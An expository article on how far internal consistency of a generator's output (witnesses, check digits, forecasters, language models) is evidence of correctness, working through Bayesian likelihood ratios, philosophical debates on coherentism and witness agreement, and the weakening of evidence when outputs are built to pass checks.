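# How much internal consistency of a generator's output confirms that the output is correct

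## What it takes for consistency to be evidence

Internal consistency is agreement among the parts of what a single source produces, as when a witness's story does not contradict itself, a thermometer gives the same reading twice, or a set of accounts adds up. Courts, laboratories and auditors treat such agreement as a sign of truth, and researchers who test AI systems rely on it when they have no correct answers to compare against. The inference from consistency to correctness is probabilistic. Its strength ranges from conclusive to nil, depending on how much more often correct answers pass a given consistency test than incorrect answers do.

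### Generators, outputs and checks

A *generator* is any source that produces answers, whether a person, an instrument, a program or a model. Its *output* is whatever someone has to judge, such as one number, a ten-page statement or a hundred replies. An output is *correct* when it matches the facts, whether or not it is plausible, well argued or consistent with the generator's other answers. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, its modern defenders typically understand truth as correspondence with reality, or take the notion for granted, and offer coherence only as a ground for belief.

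A *consistency check* tests whether parts of an output stand in an expected relation, and the person who runs it need not know the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea an exact form. Take a relation R among questions and a relation S among answers, such that whenever R holds among the questions, S must hold among the true answers. A generator f is consistent with respect to the pair if, for all questions x₁, x₂ and so on,

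R(x₁, x₂, …) implies S(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

Their example is a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. To be consistent, the forecaster must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win the cup without doing so. Checking this requires knowing how the tournament works, but nothing about the players.

### Four kinds of consistency

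"Consistency" can mean four different things. The most familiar is the absence of contradiction within one output. A statement that puts the same man in both Leeds and London at nine o'clock is inconsistent in this sense. Some contradictions involve more than two claims. Suppose an output says of a single race that Paul finished ahead of Omar, Omar ahead of Luis, and Luis ahead of Paul. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot, so a reader who compares them only in pairs will miss the contradiction.

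Being free of contradiction is a weak property. In the philosopher Laurence BonJour's 1985 account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is only the minimum condition for coherence, which also requires the parts to support one another. For example, the claims that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the same type of gun as the robber, and that he deposited a large sum in his bank the next day support one another. None follows from the others, but each makes the others more likely. The claims that John was at the scene and that copper conducts electricity are consistent but don't support each other.

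A generator can also give the same answer when someone repeats the question. How strongly this supports the answer depends on whether the generator could have answered differently. A pocket calculator with a faulty circuit may return the same wrong product every time, so repeating the calculation won't expose the error. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same question can disagree, and agreement among runs is at least not guaranteed.

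Giving compatible answers to linked questions is harder for a generator than repeating the same answer. The World Cup forecast is one example of linked questions. Fluri and colleagues used others, such as that the number of people who have climbed Everest cannot fall over time, and that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to one. A generator can answer a repeated question consistently and still do badly on linked ones. When Fluri and colleagues gave reworded versions of the same forecasting question to two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the forecasts often differed widely. They also asked the identical question four times and found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements, while the wording accounted for the rest.

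Finally, an output may pass the generator's own check, as when a bookkeeper adds a column again, a mathematician rereads her proof, or a language model answers "yes" when asked whether its last answer was right. Here, consistency means that the answer and the verdict on it agree. Because both come from the same source, whatever caused a mistake in the answer may also affect the verdict.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

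Bayes' rule relates the probability of a claim after seeing some evidence to its probability before. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A horse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5, for example, has a 7/12 chance of winning.

Write "pass" for the event that an output passes some check, and read the upright bar as "given". Bayes' rule yields

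P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) / P(pass),

and the same with "incorrect" in place of "correct". Dividing the one equation by the other removes P(pass), which is often hard to estimate, and leaves

P(correct | pass) / P(incorrect | pass) = [P(correct) / P(incorrect)] × [P(pass | correct) / P(pass | incorrect)].

In words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the output is correct before and after the check. The *likelihood ratio*, the last fraction, is the probability that a correct output passes divided by the probability that an incorrect one does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that for a medical test, this is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate.

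A pass supports the output only if the ratio P(pass | correct) / P(pass | incorrect) is above 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. It is easy to give only the numerator. For example, "An honest witness would tell a consistent story" may well be true, but it is a claim only about P(pass | correct). It supports the witness's story only when combined with an estimate of how often a mistaken or dishonest witness would also tell a consistent story.

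### The check digit

Payment card numbers end in a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the digits before it. Working from right to left, the issuer doubles the first of those digits and every second one after it, subtracting 9 from any result above 9. The issuer adds these results to the remaining digits and chooses the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of 10. For 1789372997 the sum is 56, so the check digit is 4 and the full number is 17893729974. Exactly one of the ten possible final digits fits any given set of preceding digits, so a wrong number with arbitrary digits passes one time in ten.

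Suppose a clerk copies a card number from a paper form. He gets it right half the time, and his wrong copies have arbitrary digits. A correct copy always passes the checksum and a wrong copy passes with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1/0.1 = 10. The prior odds that the copy is correct are 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the posterior odds after a pass are 10, which is a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91.

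Now suppose that the number comes from a program working from a damaged record. The program invents any missing digits, then calculates the check digit from the result and adds it to the end. Suppose also that this program is right half the time, as in the earlier case, although that is generous. All its numbers pass the check, including the wrong ones, because the check digit is calculated from whatever digits precede it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1 = 1, and the probability that the number is correct stays at 0.5.

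With 2,000 numbers from each source, the count comes out as follows.

| Source | Correct numbers that pass | Wrong numbers that pass | Share of passing numbers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 0.91 |
| Program | 1,000 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.50 |

The clerk's number and the program's number may be identical, in which case the formula gives the same result for both. That result carries different weight as evidence because the two numbers were produced differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that how a result bears on a hypothesis depends on the conditions of the observation, so a description of those conditions belongs among the premises. When the program's output was built to pass, the premises should include that fact as well as the fact that the number passes.

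The clerk's ratio of 10 also depends on his mistakes being arbitrary. Real copying errors often consist of one mistyped digit or two adjacent digits swapped. The formula detects every single-digit error and nearly every adjacent swap. If the clerk made only single-digit errors, none of his wrong numbers would pass, so a pass would prove the number correct. But the formula misses a swap between 09 and 90, and if that were the only mistake he made, the ratio would fall to 1. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on both the check and the kind of errors being made.

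A high ratio also doesn't make an output probably correct if few outputs were correct to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with almost the same ratio as the clerk's, in which an American who was alive on 1 January 2000 is picked at random. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died that year and 5.6% of those who survived it, so learning that the person was at least 75 multiplies the odds of death by about 10. The probability of death rises only from 0.9% to 8.2%, so the person very probably survived. Similarly, if a clerk copied only one number in a hundred correctly, about 9% of the numbers that passed would be correct.

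### More than one check

Suppose the clerk's number has a second check digit, which the issuer calculates with a different formula, and a wrong number has a one in ten chance of passing the second check, whether or not it passes the first. The two ratios multiply to 100, and a number that passes both checks has a probability of about 0.99 of being correct. Running the first check twice also gives two passes, but the second result is certain to match the first, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

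What separates these cases is *conditional independence*. Two results are conditionally independent when, given the truth of the matter, one makes the other neither more nor less likely. With A for "the output is correct" and E₁ and E₂ for the two results, this takes two equations:

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)

P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

Repeating the first formula violates the second equation, because a wrong number passes the first time with probability 0.1, but once it has passed, it passes again with probability 1.

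Conditionally independent results can still be correlated. With two different formulas, the chance of passing the second is 0.55 before anyone runs the first, and about 0.92 once the number has passed it, because the first pass makes the number more likely to be correct. The results are connected only through whether the number is correct. Philosophers say that this fact "screens off" one result from the other, and they use the same two equations to describe independent witnesses. If wrong outputs that pass one check tend to pass the next as well, the second equation fails, and multiplying the separate ratios overstates the evidence.

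### Failing and passing

A failed check proves that the clerk's number is wrong, whatever the prior probability that it was correct. None of his correct numbers fails and nine in ten of his wrong ones do, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0/0.9 = 0, and the posterior probability that the number is correct is also zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the probabilistic form of falsification, in which a hypothesis is refuted when a result occurs that was impossible under it. This conclusion does not depend on who produced the number. The weight of a pass does, because P(pass | incorrect) depends on how the generator goes wrong, which cannot be determined from the output alone.

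Fluri and colleagues built their method on this asymmetry. A single violation shows that a generator has made an error, but proving that it never violates a relation means covering every possible input, which is out of reach for most properties. They found violations even in Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and its rating should not change if the two sides trade places on the board. Across 400,000 positions from a database of games, the two ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases. An amateur can tell that at least one rating in each of those pairs is wrong without knowing the true value of either position. In the other 99.6%, the ratings may be right or may be wrong by about the same amount on both boards.

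Whether an engine passes a consistency check also depends on how thoroughly someone looks for failures. In a related check on rotated and reflected boards, the researchers replaced random positions with a search that favoured positions where Leela's outputs were inconsistent, and found up to nine times more failures.

A failed consistency check shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one. If the forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, either figure may be right. A long witness statement that gives two dates for the same meeting is not entirely correct, but it may still be right on every point that matters to the case.

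A failed check proves that an output is wrong only if correct outputs cannot fail it. Fluri and colleagues mostly used checks of this kind, but they acknowledged that some of their paraphrases might be read as describing a different event, in which case two different forecasts could both be right. Suppose that correct outputs fail a looser check one time in twenty and incorrect ones fail it half the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which makes an error more likely but doesn't prove one.

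The plainest reason for caution when an output passes a consistency check is an old objection to coherentism. For any coherent system of beliefs, one can conceive of equally coherent systems that contradict it. At most one of these systems can be wholly true, so a check based only on relations within a system will pass many false ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, which brings in something besides coherence.

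If correct outputs always pass a consistency check, a pass at least slightly raises the probability that the output is correct, unless the pass was already certain. The program that calculates its own check digits supplies only numbers that are certain to pass, so a pass doesn't change the probability that they are correct.

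## Agreement between independent sources

Agreement between two generators can be far stronger evidence than one generator's agreement with itself, because the second has a separate chance of being right and can make different mistakes. Philosophers have worked out how much stronger mainly by thinking about witnesses to a crime. They wanted to know whether beliefs can make one another credible when none is credible alone.

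### Lewis and BonJour on witnesses

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the standard argument in 1946. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who, without consulting one another, tell the same detailed story. Each report may do little to confirm the story, and the story may have been improbable to begin with, but Lewis held that the agreement makes it highly probable, because "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". A false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories. Lewis compared chance agreement among false witnesses to repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large number of marbles.

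Lewis required that the witnesses report independently and that each report have some credibility of its own, however slight. The first condition is why the police question suspects separately. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) quotes the remark that if agreement counted in favour of a story its tellers had settled beforehand, liars who colluded "would be working in the interest of truth". Lewis needed the argument for memory, because nobody can compare a memory with the past. Memories can, however, fit one another and fit present experience, and he thought that this could make them nearly certain if each began with a little credibility.

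In 1985 BonJour reused Lewis's example of the witnesses but dropped the condition that each witness have some initial credibility. He was defending coherentism, which holds that a belief has no credibility apart from its relations to other beliefs. He wrote that Lewis's example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". He argued that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. He applied the same reasoning to beliefs that come to a person without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk.

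### Ten suspects

A small model shows who was right. One of k suspects is guilty, and each is equally likely to be the culprit. Each witness names the culprit with probability r and otherwise names one of the k − 1 innocent suspects uniformly at random, so each innocent suspect is named with probability (1 − r)/(k − 1). Given who the culprit is, the witnesses' reports are independent.

Now n witnesses all name Forbes. If Forbes is guilty, the probability of this is rⁿ. If he is innocent, it is [(1 − r)/(k − 1)]ⁿ. Each witness therefore contributes a likelihood ratio of

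L = r(k − 1)/(1 − r),

and since the prior odds that Forbes is guilty are 1 to k − 1, the posterior odds are Lⁿ/(k − 1). As a probability, this is

P(Forbes is guilty | n witnesses name him) = rⁿ / (rⁿ + (k − 1)[(1 − r)/(k − 1)]ⁿ).

For a single witness the formula reduces to r. With ten suspects and witnesses who are right half the time, L is 9. The odds that Forbes is guilty start at 1/9, rise to 1 after one witness names Forbes, and rise to 9 after a second does, so the probability of guilt goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9.

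| Witnesses who all name Forbes | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.10 | under 0.01 |

A witness with r = 0.1 does no better than someone who picks a name at random, so L is 1, and even a thousand such witnesses would leave the probability at 0.1. The column for r = 0.1 therefore doesn't rise, contrary to BonJour's claim that it should. Witnesses with r = 0.05 do worse than chance, so each additional one who accuses Forbes makes him more likely to be innocent. Lewis's condition that each report have some credibility means that r must exceed 1/k.

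The gain in the other columns arises because mistaken witnesses tend to name different people. Two witnesses with r = 0.5 are both right with probability 0.25 and both wrong with probability 0.25. They always agree when both are right, but only one time in nine when both are wrong, because there are nine innocent people to choose from. The probability that they name the same innocent person is therefore about 0.028, and 0.25/0.278, or 90%, of all agreements are correct. If every mistaken witness instead named the same innocent man, perhaps because he looks like the culprit, wrong pairs would agree as often as right ones, and an agreement would be correct only 50% of the time, the same as one witness's answer.

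The formula also shows that Lewis was right about how little credibility witnesses need. Witnesses with r = 0.2 are wrong four times out of five, yet agreement among six of them raises the probability above 0.9. With r = 0.11, barely better than chance, it takes 42. Lewis also held that nobody can assign a figure to the initial credibility of memories, and that nobody needs to as long as it is positive. Olsson objects that the amount of agreement required depends on that figure. Someone who knows only that r is above 0.1 cannot tell whether two agreeing witnesses are enough or whether it would take more than forty.

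### Why nothing comes from nothing

The flat column is an instance of a theorem that Michael Huemer published in 1997. Let A be the claim that two witnesses both make, and E₁ and E₂ their reports. Three statements cannot all be true:

- The reports are conditionally independent, given whether A is true.
- Neither report has any credibility by itself: P(A | E₁) = P(A) and P(A | E₂) = P(A).
- Together they support the claim: P(A | E₁, E₂) > P(A).

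If a report leaves the probability of A unchanged, its likelihood ratio is 1. When two such reports are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply to 1, so their agreement also leaves the probability of A unchanged. Huemer gave this proof under the heading "Coherentism refuted", as Poston (2021) notes in *Coherence & Confirmation*.

Olsson extended the theorem to witnesses who say different things that fit together. Helen says that Robert has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. Each claim makes the other more likely. But if neither report alone changes the probability of its claim, and each depends only on the fact it reports, then hearing both does not change the probability that Robert is an armed professional criminal.

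It is easy to see why BonJour thought otherwise. Two witnesses who pick names at random will both accuse Forbes only one time in a hundred, and so unlikely an event seems to demand an explanation. Yet it is just as unlikely if Forbes is guilty as if he is innocent. It can point towards truth-telling only if there was some chance that the witnesses were truthful, and Olsson built a model with that chance in it, which Poston sets out. Jones and Smith are either both perfectly reliable, with probability p, or both guessing. A guesser accuses Forbes with probability h, which is also the prior probability that Forbes is guilty. Schubert and Olsson (2012), in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, defend this last assumption with a line-up of equally likely suspects, from which an unbiased guesser picks each equally often. The results are

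P(guilty | one accuses him) = p + h(1 − p)

P(guilty | both accuse him) = [p + h²(1 − p)] / [p + h(1 − p)].

Suppose there are ten suspects, so h is 0.1, and p is 0.05, so the witnesses are very probably guessing. One accusation raises the probability of guilt from 0.10 to 0.145, and a second, matching accusation raises it to 0.41. The probability that the witnesses are reliable stays at 0.05 after the first accusation and rises to 0.34 after the second. BonJour was therefore right that agreement can make truth-telling much more probable, but wrong that it can do so when the separate reports are worthless. In this model, a single report is worthless only if p is zero, and then no amount of agreement will make the witnesses more likely to be reliable.

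### Reports that count only together

Huemer later withdrew his refutation. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, argued that a coherentist can reject the theorem's assumptions, and Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, singled out conditional independence. Its purpose was to exclude the witness who asks another what he is going to say and repeats it. A weaker condition also excludes him, namely that when A is false, one witness's asserting it does not make the other more likely to assert it. Lewis's own definition of independence was of this weaker kind, as Olsson points out, although Olsson considers it too weak for the purpose. What the coherentist needs, according to Huemer, is only

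P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not A).

Given that one witness has asserted A, the other must be more likely to concur if A is true than if it is false.

Suppose there are 200 burglaries. The back door was locked in half of them, and two neighbours may or may not say it was locked.

| Who says that the door was locked | Door locked | Door unlocked | Share locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neighbours | 40 | 10 | 0.8 |
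| Only Ann | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Only Bill | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 | 0.8 |

Ann says "locked" in 50 of the 100 cases where it was locked and in 50 of the 100 where it wasn't, so her report alone is no evidence either way, and the same is true of Bill's. Their agreement still raises the probability that it was locked from 0.5 to 0.8, which is consistent with the laws of probability.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) shows that the negative results do not apply to testimonies that agree on incidental details. Suppose that Forbes is guilty with probability 0.1 and that two witnesses are each as likely to accuse him if he is innocent as if he is guilty. If he is guilty, both saw him and report the true colour of his hat, which is equally likely to be any of ten colours. If he is innocent, each independently picks one of the ten at random. One accusation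 that mentions a green hat is equally probable either way, so it leaves the probability of guilt at 0.1. Two accusations that both mention a green hat are ten times as probable if he is guilty, and raise the probability of guilt to 0.53. Two that mention different colours would clear him. The reports are not conditionally independent given Forbes's guilt, because both witnesses saw the same hat.

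In the last row of the burglary table, neither neighbour says that the door was locked, yet it probably was. Huemer found that this follows from a general rule. Whenever two individually worthless reports jointly support a claim, the absence of both supports it too. Averaged across Bill's possible responses, Ann's report leaves the probability unchanged, so if it raises the probability when Bill agrees, it must lower it when he doesn't. Bill's silence also leaves the probability unchanged on average, so if it lowers the probability when Ann speaks, it must raise it when she is silent too.

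To escape this, Huemer redefined a witness as lacking credibility if his assertion of A leaves the probability of A unchanged when the other witness does *not* assert A. The three conditions are then consistent, and silence no longer counts as support. But ordinary, moderately reliable witnesses also satisfy the new definition. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time about a yes-or-no question whose answers start out equally likely. A "yes" from one and a "no" from the other leave the probability of "yes" at 0.5, while two yeses raise it to 0.69. One "yes", before the other witness is heard, raises it to 0.6. A report that raises the probability when the other witness agrees, and leaves it unchanged when he doesn't, raises it on average, so such witnesses have the individual credibility that Lewis required.

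Poston keeps the assumption of conditional independence but disputes what the theorem means for someone in the middle of an inquiry. One night he saw a curious shadow in his small son's bedroom and dismissed it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", which Poston took for play. When his six-year-old daughter said "Oh, it's a snake" a few days after that, he connected the three events, and a search turned up a snake. In his view, none of the three had changed his opinion before he connected them, and their coherence showed him that each was evidence. The theorem implies that the reports' agreement is relevant only if the separate reports are, but it does not require anyone to have noticed their relevance first.

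Poston compares this to a coin that someone assumes is fair. After 723 heads in 1,000 tosses, the sensible response is to drop the assumption, but Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of 1. He therefore adds a rule, adapted from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, for returning to one's underlying standards of evidence. He also reports the obvious reply, that an ideal reasoner would have given the toddler's remark a tiny weight from the start, and answers that a person can be rational without doing so. The story is a convincing description of how people come to take weak evidence seriously, but it helps BonJour less, because the agreement persuades Poston only once he grants the reports some chance of being about a real snake.

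Poston's other model adds a separate statement, C, that the evidence is coherent. In this model, someone who hears one isolated report also learns that C is false, and learning both must leave the probability of the hypothesis unchanged. Poston gives a distribution in which the probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.98 given two reports and C. But summing the entries of the same distribution shows that, when nothing is known about C, the probability is 0.66 given only one of the reports and 0.90 given only the other. As with Huemer's new definition, the reports lack credibility only for someone who already knows that they do not cohere. Poston also acknowledges that his conditions allow other distributions in which coherent reports lower the probability of the hypothesis.

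### Whether more coherence means more probability

Knowing that witnesses are independent and individually credible does not settle whether a more coherent set of reports is always more probable. Answering that question requires a measure of coherence, and philosophers have proposed many. A simple one divides the probability that two claims are both true by the probability that at least one is true, so it always equals 1 when witnesses say the same thing. Tomoji Shogenji's 1999 measure is P(A and B)/[P(A) × P(B)]. For two identical claims this equals 1/P(A), so agreement on a more specific claim scores higher. For example, two witnesses who both name Steve score higher than two who both say that it was Steve, Martin or David.

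The relevant probability is also that of the claims given that sources reported them. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is not a guide to truth, because adding a claim can make a story more coherent while giving it one more way to be false. For example, learning that Tweety is a penguin reconciles the claims that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety cannot fly, yet all three claims are jointly less probable than the original two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this comparison leaves out the fact that somebody reported the third claim. Once the probabilities take the reports into account, a larger and more coherent set can be more probable than the smaller one. Later writers therefore call a measure of coherence *truth conducive* if a higher score means a higher probability given the reports, other things being equal.

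Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in a 2003 book that no measure meets this standard. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give a short version. Independent sources each report one claim, and all have the same likelihood ratio L. Let a₀ be the prior probability that none of the n claims is false, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. Every false claim makes the full set of reports L times less likely, so

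P(all true | all reported) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + … + aₙ/Lⁿ).

They then compare two sets of three claims, here called X and Y.

| Set | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | All true, if L = 10 | All true, if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When the witnesses are reliable, the only serious risk is that a single claim is false, which is more probable in X, so Y is more likely to be entirely true. With unreliable witnesses, there is also a real chance that two claims are false. This is far more probable in Y, so X is then more likely to be entirely true. A coherence measure that uses only the probabilities of the claims must rank the sets the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one case whichever set it ranks higher. A tie would be wrong in both, because equally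 coherent sets would have to be equally probable.

The proof shows that four assumptions cannot all be true: coherence is a property of whole sets of claims, it depends only on the claims' probabilities, any two sets can be ranked by it, and more coherence means a higher probability when all else is equal. Bovens and Hartmann liken this to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining voters' preferences meets four modest demands. They would give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked. A list of symptoms that all indicate one disease is plainly more coherent than a list of symptoms that rarely occur together, but when some items support each other and others conflict, there may be no answer to which set is more coherent. The problem does not arise with only two claims and the same a₀.

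Olsson's impossibility result, published in 2005, can be shown with just two witnesses who say the same thing, as in the model of Jones and Smith. Suppose they agree on one of ten suspects, or on one of two. If p is 0.05, the probability of guilt is 0.41 with ten suspects and 0.55 with two. If p is 0.5, it is 0.92 with ten and 0.83 with two. Any measure that gives the two agreements different scores therefore ranks them wrongly for one of these values of p. The overlap measure avoids this error only because it gives every complete agreement a score of 1, and so doesn't distinguish between them. Olsson concludes that no measure can be both truth conducive and informative about such cases.

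Bovens and Hartmann's proof fixes the prior probability that all the claims are true and treats the witnesses' reliability as known. Olsson's proof lets that prior vary and fixes only the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable, which may rise when the witnesses agree.

Much of the response concerns what "other things being equal" should cover. *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) discusses several ways a coherentist might deflect both results. Huemer proposes holding fixed the prior probability of each separate claim. This disqualifies the table above, because the claims in X have an average prior of 0.28 and those in Y one of 0.42, but which set is more probable can still depend on L. In one set of four interchangeable claims, all are true with probability 0.10, exactly two are false with probability 0.54, and all are false with probability 0.36.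 In another such set, all are true with probability 0.10, exactly one is false with probability 0.09, and exactly three are false with probability 0.81. Every claim in both sets has a prior of 0.37, yet the first set is more probable when L = 10 (0.95 against 0.91) and the second is more probable when L = 2 (0.41 against 0.39). One could hold still more fixed, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this might end up making coherence truth conducive by definition.

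Others deny that coherence depends only on what the witnesses say. Huemer points out that two people who each assert A and one person who asserts it twice produce reports with identical contents, but only the two people's agreement gives any added reason to believe A. Schubert and Olsson describe a case in which two witnesses accuse Jones, a third vouches for one of them and a fourth vouches for the other. These four statements clearly support one another, but a standard measure of mutual support gives the same result when the last two witnesses talk about tomorrow's wind and the American economy instead. This is because the content of "Jones did it" has no bearing on whether a witness is reliable, and the accusations are connected to the witnesses' reliability only by the fact that two people made them independently.

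Gregory Wheeler (2012) and Wheeler and Richard Scheines (2013) questioned the independence assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, they also suggested asking whether coherence indicates that the sources are reliable, rather than that their claims are true. In the Jones and Smith model it does. With p = 0.05, agreement on one of ten suspects raises the probability of reliability to 0.34, while agreement on one of two raises it only to 0.10. Shogenji's measure ranks these cases correctly, and Schubert and Olsson note that it also ranks cases correctly in a variety of settings, but Schubert has since proved that no measure does so in all of them. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, most cases of higher coherence were also cases of higher probability for almost all the established measures, so a coherence score is usually a fair guide to which of two sets of independent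 reports to prefer. The score doesn't show how probable the preferred set is, since that also depends on how often each source is right and where its errors fall.

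## Output that was built to be consistent

The witnesses in these models may be wrong, but they don't adjust their reports to make them consistent. Many generators do, as when an embezzler makes the books balance or a suspect revises his alibi until it has no gaps. If an observer knows that a generator built its output to pass a consistency check, passing is no evidence that the output is correct, as with the program that calculated its own check digits. Usually the observer doesn't know whether an alibi is consistent because it is true or because the suspect revised it. The more likely it is that he revised it, the weaker its consistency is as evidence that it is true.

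### Two explanations for a pass

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to use Bayesian networks to weigh rival explanations. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for a proposition, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) uses the example of a wet pavement. Either rain or a sprinkler can wet it, so seeing it wet makes both more likely. Then seeing that the sprinkler is on makes rain less likely again. This drop in the probability of one possible cause of an observation when another cause turns out to be present is called *explaining away*.

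Explaining away also links causes that are otherwise unrelated. Pearl (2013), in *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives the example of a physician who, after finding evidence of one disease, becomes less confident that the patient has another, although the patient could have both. Independent causes become linked only once somebody observes their common effect or a consequence of that effect, such as a passer-by slipping on the wet pavement.

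An output can pass a consistency check because it is true or because it was built to be consistent. Truth may be a cause only in a loose sense, but *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (2013) points out that intercausal reasoning depends on the probabilities and doesn't require real causation.

Let q be the probability that the generator built the output to pass, and suppose for now that this has nothing to do with whether the output is correct. Built output always passes. Of the rest, correct outputs pass with probability a and incorrect ones with probability b. Adding up the two ways of passing gives

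P(pass | correct) = q + (1 − q)a

P(pass | incorrect) = q + (1 − q)b,

so the likelihood ratio for a pass is

[q + (1 − q)a] / [q + (1 − q)b].

The table uses a = 1 and compares a check that one in ten incorrect outputs passes by luck with a stricter check that one in a thousand passes.

| q | Ratio if b = 0.1 | Ratio if b = 0.001 | 1/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
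| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio cannot exceed 1/q, however strict the check, because its numerator is a probability, which is at most 1, and its denominator is at least q. If a detective thinks there is a 5% chance that a suspect rehearsed his alibi, consistent details can multiply the odds that the alibi is true by at most 20, no matter how many he compares.

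The ceiling also limits how much adding checks can help. Three conditionally independent checks, each with b = 0.1, have a combined b of 0.001, but an output built to satisfy all three passes all three. At q = 0.1, adding the second and third checks raises the ratio only from 5.3 to 9.9. Learning enough about how the output was produced to bring q down to 0.01 would then raise the ratio to 91. Once a check is reasonably strict, an investigator usually gains more by asking how the generator arrived at the output than by making the check stricter, unless they can find a check that the output was not built to pass.

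### Learning how the output was made

Suppose a generator is right half the time and builds half of its outputs to pass a consistency check, whether or not they are correct. In 400 outputs, each of the four combinations occurs 100 times.

| | Correct outputs that pass | Incorrect outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Built to pass | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Not built to pass | 100 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

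Before anyone runs the check, knowing whether an output was built doesn't help predict whether it is correct, because half the outputs in each row are correct. Once the output passes, that knowledge matters a great deal. Of the 310 outputs that pass, 200 are correct, so a pass raises the probability of correctness from 0.5 to 0.645. If the observer then learns that the generator built the output, only the top row applies and the probability falls back to 0.5. If he learns that it didn't, the probability rises to 100/110, or 0.91.

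Passing the consistency check also raises the probability that the output was built to be consistent, again from 0.5 to 0.645. If the output later proves to be wrong, that probability rises to 0.91, because few wrong outputs pass by luck.

Finding one cause of an effect can also make another cause more likely, which is the reverse of explaining away. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of flammable material and a source of ignition, which together cause a fire. For someone who has seen smoke, finding the flammable material makes a source of ignition more likely. With truth and construction, explaining away occurs whenever a exceeds b, meaning that the check would be evidence if nobody had prepared for it.

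This depends on building for consistency working equally well for right and wrong outputs. Someone determined to get a proof past a reliable proof-checking program can succeed only if the theorem follows from the axioms, so his determination is no reason to doubt the result. Suppose efforts to pass succeed with probability s on correct outputs and t on incorrect ones. Learning about the effort then lowers the probability that a passing output is correct only if s/t is less than a/b.

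### When generators build because they don't know

A generator is often more likely to build an output to be consistent when it lacks the right answer. A student who hasn't solved a problem, for example, has to invent the steps that he could otherwise just write down. Suppose that a generator is right half the time and builds 20% of its correct outputs and 80% of its incorrect ones to be consistent, with a = 1 and b = 0.1. All of its correct outputs pass. Of every 100 incorrect ones, 80 pass because the generator built them to, and 2 of the other 20 pass by chance. A pass then raises the probability that an output is correct only from 0.5 to 100/182, or about 0.55. Learning that the output was built to be consistent lowers it to 0.2, because the generator builds incorrect outputs four times as often as correct ones.

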